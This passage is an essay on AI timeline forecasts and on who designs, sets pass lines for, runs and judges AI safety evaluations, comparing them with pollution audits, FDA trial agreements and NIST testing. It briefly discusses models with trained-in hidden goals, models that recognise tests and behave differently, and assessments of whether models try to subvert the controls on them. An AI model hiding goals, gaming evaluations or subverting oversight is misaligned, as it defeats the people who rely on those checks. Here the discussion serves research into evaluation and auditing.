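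So far, the results have changed the forecast dates. One forecast milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then to November 2027 in August.

The biggest surprise came in the autumn, when METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up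 that large by November at under 4%.

The forecasters kept the model and threw out the simulated futures that didn't match the new figure. The remaining ones gave a median date of February 2027 for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. The forecasters also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They considered why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

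Discarding simulated futures that don't match events is a good way to update a model that is basically right. It can't show that the model is basically wrong, because with enough simulations some will match almost anything. To test that, the forecasters would have to compare their model with a rival. Their model gave the speed-up at most a 4% chance, so the result would favour a rival that had given it 20% by at least 5 to 1. If the model's figure was exactly 4%, the result would favour it by 10 to 1 over a slower rival that had given the speed-up 0.4%. Most critics of *AI 2027* expected slower progress, so keeping the model was defensible. But no published rule would have made the forecasters drop it, and if progress had fallen equally far short of the forecast, the same procedure could have kept the model and moved the date back.

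It is also unclear what caused Anthropic's acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later, in which case AI assistance explains much less of the change. Tadepalli (2026) suspects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments contributed. One doubling fits all of these explanations, but a second one at OpenAI, without a new training method or a jump in computing power, would suggest that AI is speeding up its own development.

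### Naming the observations in advance

An outsider has written tests for another forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided, and specifies what evidence would change each verdict.

The same approach is harder to apply to the AI Futures Project's full model, which has 33 parameters. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing just one of them could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. But in August, Lifland and colleagues also published a model with only three. It assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially, where an uplift of 2 means that AI makes programmers twice as fast:

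months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2 now, that 20 is needed, and that the doubling time is five months. Those estimates require log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and give a date of May 2028. The next table shows what observation would count against each estimate and how the date would change if the other two stayed the same.

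| Step | August 2026 estimate | Observation that would count against it | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift now | 2 | A trial with representative programmers finds 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | Repeated trials find that it takes 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Uplift needed | 20 | A company with an uplift of 20 still can't do without its engineers, and needs 32 | September 2028 |

The doubling time is the easiest to test soon. Uplift should reach 5 by June 2027 if the doubling time is five months, but only 3 if it is ten months. The forecasters could announce now that they would adopt the slower rate if the result is below 4.

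Forecasters would also have to say in advance how they will measure uplift. METR's latest trial found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average, which is probably too high. Starting from 4 instead of 1.2 brings the forecast date forward by about 20 months. A forecaster who chose between the trial and the survey after seeing both could defend almost any date before 2030.

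These three steps only give a date for automated coding. A model of catastrophe also has to explain how AI gets from there to superintelligence, and why that would be dangerous. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the first part into a loop. Better AI does more research work, the extra work increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. Each link could fail visibly:

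- New models might score higher on tests without doing much more useful research.
- They might do more research while overall progress stayed the same, because experiments had to wait for computer chips. Davidson thinks the recent doubling in speed rules out the strongest version of this bottleneck, but not one that appears later.
- Total research effort might keep growing while each further improvement became so much harder that progress slowed down.

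Even if the loop works, it may only produce AI that is superhuman at AI research. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence has no bearing on whether such AI would soon surpass experts in everything else, which could require data that is slow to collect. If AI had far outperformed human AI researchers for two years and still lagged behind experts in fields with little data, that would count heavily against the claim that superintelligence would follow quickly.

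Other forecasts show why it helps to publish each step separately. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" model estimated when human-level AI would arrive, and Tom Davidson's 2023 update moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts how John Crox could check Davidson's model in 2025 against measurements of what had happened since 2020, without waiting for human-level AI.

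None of these observations would show that superintelligent AI is safe. A later date gives people more time to prepare, but the catastrophe could be just as likely when that date arrives. To lower their estimate of the danger itself, the forecasters would need evidence against their claim that companies are not on track to align AI that can replace human researchers. In one possible test, one team would train hidden goals into some models in a series of increasingly capable ones, and another team would look for the goals without knowing which models had been altered. If the second team kept finding nearly all of the hidden goals as the models improved, the estimated risk should fall. The forecasters could say now how many of the goals the second team would have to find, and how far the estimate would then fall.

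## Who could set the pass and fail conditions instead

The forecasters could let someone else decide how many hidden goals the second team must find. Any test involves four jobs: writing it, setting the pass mark, running it, and deciding what follows from the result. People tend to call a test "independent" when an outsider does any one of these. For Mythos 5.1, outsiders helped run the tests, and Anthropic did the other three jobs.

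The value of involving an outsider depends on which job the outsider takes over. If the test is lax, a pass will mean little even if an outsider runs it flawlessly. Handing over only the final decision may not help either, since in the persuasion model the reader makes that decision and still gains nothing from a test the developer designed with it in mind.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on running a test comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year. A state regulator decided the penalties, and the plants didn't choose the pollutants or the legal limits, but they chose and paid the auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably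 not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

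Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

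Suppose that 40% of readings should have exceeded the limit and that clean plants always pass. Under the old rules, 29 of every 40 excessive readings would have passed, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favor of the plant being clean. Under the new rules, with the same limits, only 6 of every 40 would have passed, and the ratio would be about 6.7.

Under the old system, the regulator already recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing a plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. These safeguards did little good while a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. With repeat visits alone, for example, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation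 for leniency.

The Gujarat case doesn't carry over neatly to AI. The limit was a number, so a second team with the right equipment could measure the same chimney again. A second team could rerun an automated hacking test in much the same way, but nobody can measure again whether a model "functionally substitutes" for an expert. Even after the reform, plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day. A model that recognises a test could do something similar, and an honest auditor might not notice.

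### Agreeing the pass line before a drug trial

In US drug regulation, the company designs and runs the trial, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve the drug. Before a major trial starts, the company can ask the FDA to agree to its design through a Special Protocol Assessment. The company submits its plan, including the endpoint (the main outcome that will decide success), the number of patients and the analysis. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. After a written agreement, the company can't change the plan on its own. The FDA can withdraw from the agreement only if, after the trial has begun, it finds a substantial scientific problem that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness.

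For non-inferiority trials, the FDA also has a method for judging the margin. The agency first estimates how much benefit the standard drug reliably showed in earlier trials against a placebo. The margin can't be larger than that benefit, or a drug no better than a placebo could pass. The agency then usually wants the new drug to keep a good part of the benefit, often half.

In the earlier example, the standard treatment cures 70% of patients. If earlier trials show that it beats a placebo by at least 12 percentage points, a 15-point margin is ruled out because it exceeds that benefit. Requiring a new drug to keep half the benefit gives a margin of 6 points. With 400 patients per group, a drug that cures 65% would then pass about 5% of the time, compared with 86% under the 15-point margin. A drug as good as the standard treatment would pass 46% of the time, so the likelihood ratio rises from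 1.2 to about 9. The company would need a bigger trial to give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing, with about 1,200 patients per group instead of the 200 or so needed under the 15-point margin.

The company keeps a lot of influence under these agreements because it proposes the comparator and the patients, and someone at the agency has to notice if those choices are too convenient. It is also hard to measure how much the agreements improve trials, since companies choose whether to ask for one. But the pass line has to satisfy someone who doesn't profit from a pass, and the reasoning behind it works back from patients' outcomes to a number. AI developers have rarely worked back from outcomes to a pass line, even when setting one for themselves.

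### Rivals and reviewers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts.

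A rival has every reason to look for faults, like the opponent in an adversarial collaboration. But it also has a reason to be polite, because the other company will be publishing about the rival's own models. In this one exchange, each company wrote and ran the tests on the other's models, but neither set a pass line for the other. The models were already on sale, so no result could have stopped a release.

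METR has gone further as a reviewer of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but other information, including its own evaluations of the model, persuaded it.

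Anthropic's next report led to a sharper disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

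1.97 and 2 don't represent meaningfully different levels of danger, but falling on one side of a pass line has consequences that falling on the other doesn't. Anthropic both took the measurement and decided which side of the line it fell on. METR could say publicly that it read the evidence differently, but it couldn't change the verdict.

### Employee-like access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in its offices, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they use company equipment and internal tools. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, published by the French technology site Clubic, Boero (2026) stressed the other main concession, that Anthropic can't veto what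 they publish. The company can still require redactions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the formal power to block their review for METR or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The redactions have mattered more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI is speeding up the company's work. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The earlier review, which Anthropic could have suppressed, was published in full, but its reviewers had seen only the company's risk report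 and so had less confidential material to leave out. Giving an evaluator better access therefore doesn't automatically give the public better evidence.

METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much they are taking on trust, which is more than most system cards allow. METR made a similar disclosure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

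### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, the evaluators Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

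Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These limits are a drawback, since a dangerous model may do damage before release. However, Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The review also suits a company that writes its own tests, because it examines whether those tests would catch what they are meant to catch.

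Apollo Research has the most clearly stated questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months on whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that they will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
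- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke it do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are unusually good targets because one can picture what would refute them. One confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third. Failing to find one is harder to interpret, as in any rule-out evaluation. It would help to know beforehand how much internal activity Apollo must search before the claim counts as passing.

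OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but says OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise, and both judgements seem right.

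### Tests that developers never see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long done two of the four jobs for face recognition software. Developers send it their programs, and it runs them on its own computers against photographs it doesn't share. Developers therefore can't tune their programs to the test photographs or quietly rerun the test until the result improves.

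NIST also picks what to measure. In 2019 it reported on tests of 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs. Many of the programs produced false matches between 10 and 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others. A vendor designing its own test might never have compared results by ethnic group. NIST publishes the error rates but leaves it to users, such as police forces and airports, to decide what rate is acceptable.

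This is more awkward with a large AI model, which normally runs on its developer's servers. The secret questions have to pass through those servers, so after the first run they stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep or read them. Evaluators could run the model on their own secure machines, or inside the company under rules that stop staff from looking at the questions. In a rule-out evaluation, secrecy would keep a developer from training a model to fail the exact tasks in the test, but whoever holds the questions would still need the skill and budget to elicit the model's full ability.

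### What the law leaves to developers

European and Californian laws have made many of the developers' promises enforceable without setting the pass conditions. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they comply. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also requires elicitation thorough enough to match what a realistic attacker could manage, and usually outside evaluators. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

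The Code sets part of the test and gives outsiders a share in running it. The developer still defines its own measurable risk tiers, justifies them, and decides whether the model falls in an acceptable one. The European Commission can challenge that decision. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore set the pass condition in a particular case, after the developer has set its own.

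California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the company. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must follow it and describe any use of outside evaluators, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. A company can change a threshold if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

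Letting the state punish a company for breaking its own rules is better than relying on a promise that nobody can enforce, and it should discourage the company from ignoring a bad result. But if the state can punish the company only for breaking those rules, the company may write vague ones, because they are harder to break and therefore legally safer.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Its signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic cited this promise as one reason for METR's new access. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore pick their auditors about a month before the standards are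 due. The standards may also let an auditor check whether a company follows sound procedures without setting a limit on how capable a model can be before the company has to stop.

| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who sets the pass line | Who runs the test | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Public authorities | Public authorities | Randomly assigned auditor | Regulator |
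| US drug trial with advance agreement | Company, with the FDA's consent | Company, with the FDA's consent | Company | FDA |
| 2025 exchange between AI developers | Rival | Nobody | Rival | Developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's own analyses added | Anthropic | Both | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Assessors, within an agreed scope | No common line | Assessors | OpenAI |
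| NIST face recognition tests | NIST | Buyer | NIST | Buyer |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, within the Code's rules | Developer | Developer, usually with outsiders | Developer, unless the Commission steps in |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within its published framework |

In AI, control over the threshold for passing has changed least. Companies have become fairly willing to let outsiders examine their work, and in some cases to let them choose what to examine, but the companies still decide what result would be bad enough to count as a failure.

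### A proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for changing this. Outside auditors would check developers' safety claims and compare each developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. They would also define their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones the developer chose, which would take the first job, and at least part of the second, out of the developer's hands.

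The plan sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditors must take on trust. At level 1, which the best current audits reach, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more private information and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

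A label like this would help readers interpret a pass. "Outside experts reviewed it" could mean that they read a report for a few days or that they searched the training records for months, and the chance of missing a serious problem differs greatly between the two. Measuring how often each kind of audit catches a planted fault would help even more, because the levels currently rank the audits without giving their error rates.

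To stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Audits would follow a standard process agreed in advance, but auditors could change methods and widen the scope if they found something unexpected. That freedom is sensible in an investigation but risky when applied to the criteria for passing. An auditor who departs from the agreed criteria should disclose it, as a researcher should disclose departures from a preregistered plan.

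They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat's central fund is an obvious model. Developers could pay into a similar fund, for example in proportion to their spending on training, and a public body could assign the auditors. There are far fewer AI developers and qualified evaluators than there were factories and audit firms in Gujarat, so random assignment would draw from a small pool, but it would still prevent a company from dismissing an auditor it was unhappy with. When Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so this part of the proposal has limited precedent.

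METR avoids the payment problem in a different way. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. But the need for access can influence an evaluator as fees did in Gujarat, since an evaluator that loses access may have little left to evaluate. Of the 15 model evaluations on METR's list, 12 were partnerships with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public, so METR didn't need permission.

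Several of the proposal's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, and would probably get more work if governments adopted it. The case for outside audits doesn't depend on trusting them, but their interest is a good reason to take seriously the non-profit body they also recommend, which would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

### Whether outsiders know enough

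Developers can fairly object that they understand their models better than outsiders do. For a long time, outsiders also saw the models too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

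This is an argument for giving outsiders better access, and embedding is an attempt to do so. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in comments reported by EconoTimes that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Evaluators are also in short supply. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and doubts that so few people could even record what the company is doing.

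The objection is strongest for writing and running a test. It is much weaker for setting the pass line, or at least for deciding how much danger is tolerable. A developer may know better than anyone how likely its model is to help with a weapon, but it has no special knowledge of how large a chance the rest of the world should accept. A public body could set that figure, and experts inside and outside the company could then argue about which test score corresponds to it. That second step is difficult, and may be impossible for some dangers at present, but the experts would at least be arguing about the right question.

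### Whether fixed tests go out of date

Anthropic gave up tests specified in advance because they became outdated too quickly, which would happen no matter who wrote them. If a regulator took two years to approve a test, the test would be designed for the abilities of models no longer in use.

Drug regulation suggests a way to handle this. The company Amarin had an agreement with the FDA for a trial of its fish-oil drug Vascepa, in which the pass line concerned triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The drug lowered them as planned. But by then, large trials of other drugs had lowered triglycerides without clearly preventing heart attacks or strokes, and in 2013 the FDA withdrew its agreement. Amarin had already begun a trial with more than 8,000 patients that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events directly. It found about 25% fewer among patients taking the drug, and in 2019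 the FDA widened the approval. (Critics have since argued that the mineral oil in the placebo made the drug look better than it was, so even this test had a comparator problem.)

Amarin had reason to feel badly treated. Still, the rule had changed because of evidence from outside the trial, and Amarin, which was hoping to pass, hadn't made the change. AI tests could have expiry dates and a procedure for someone other than the developer to decide whether to replace them early. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an audit's findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding.

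Ajeya Cotra, who built the Bio Anchors forecast and has since worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, sees a more basic problem than ageing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that what companies currently say about losing control of AI is too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks the science is too young for a fixed standard, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. This may well be right for loss of control, where the risk models are still vague, but the AI Security Institute's simulated networks gave a clear result on cyberattacks, and a government could attach a consequence to it now.

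### Whether the outsiders stay independent

Regulators and auditors can come to share the interests of the companies they oversee. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although a large majority of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence for it was insufficient, and a congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close dealings with the manufacturer, Biogen. The FDA had legal powers and decades of experience that AI evaluators lack.

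Gyges makes this case strongly against METR. METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but an examiner works for the government and a bank can't ask one to leave. The criticism of METR's authority is fair, but the suggestion that it can't be a meaningful check at all is harder to reconcile with its record. Twice in 2026, METR publicly faulted Anthropic's reasoning about the risks of automated research. But both times it also agreed that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that an Anthropic model is too dangerous to use.

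A second audit can help even when readers can't tell which auditors are honest. As an invented example, suppose a true safety claim always passes an audit, an honest auditor passes a false one 10% of the time, and a captured auditor passes everything. If one auditor in five is captured, a false claim passes a single audit 28% of the time, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 3.6, compared with 10 for an auditor known to be honest. If a second auditor, chosen separately from the same pool, repeats the work and both must agree, a false claim passes only about 8% of the time. The ratio rises to nearly 13, which is better than with one auditor known to be honest.

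As with journal reviewers, that holds only if they don't share blind spots, and AI evaluators who all depend on the developer for access may also share a reason to go easy on it. Publishing the evidence lets people chosen by neither the company nor the auditor check it. Cotra gives this as one of the main reasons to publish, because outsiders could see which evaluators were competent and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would have been most useful to these outside checkers.
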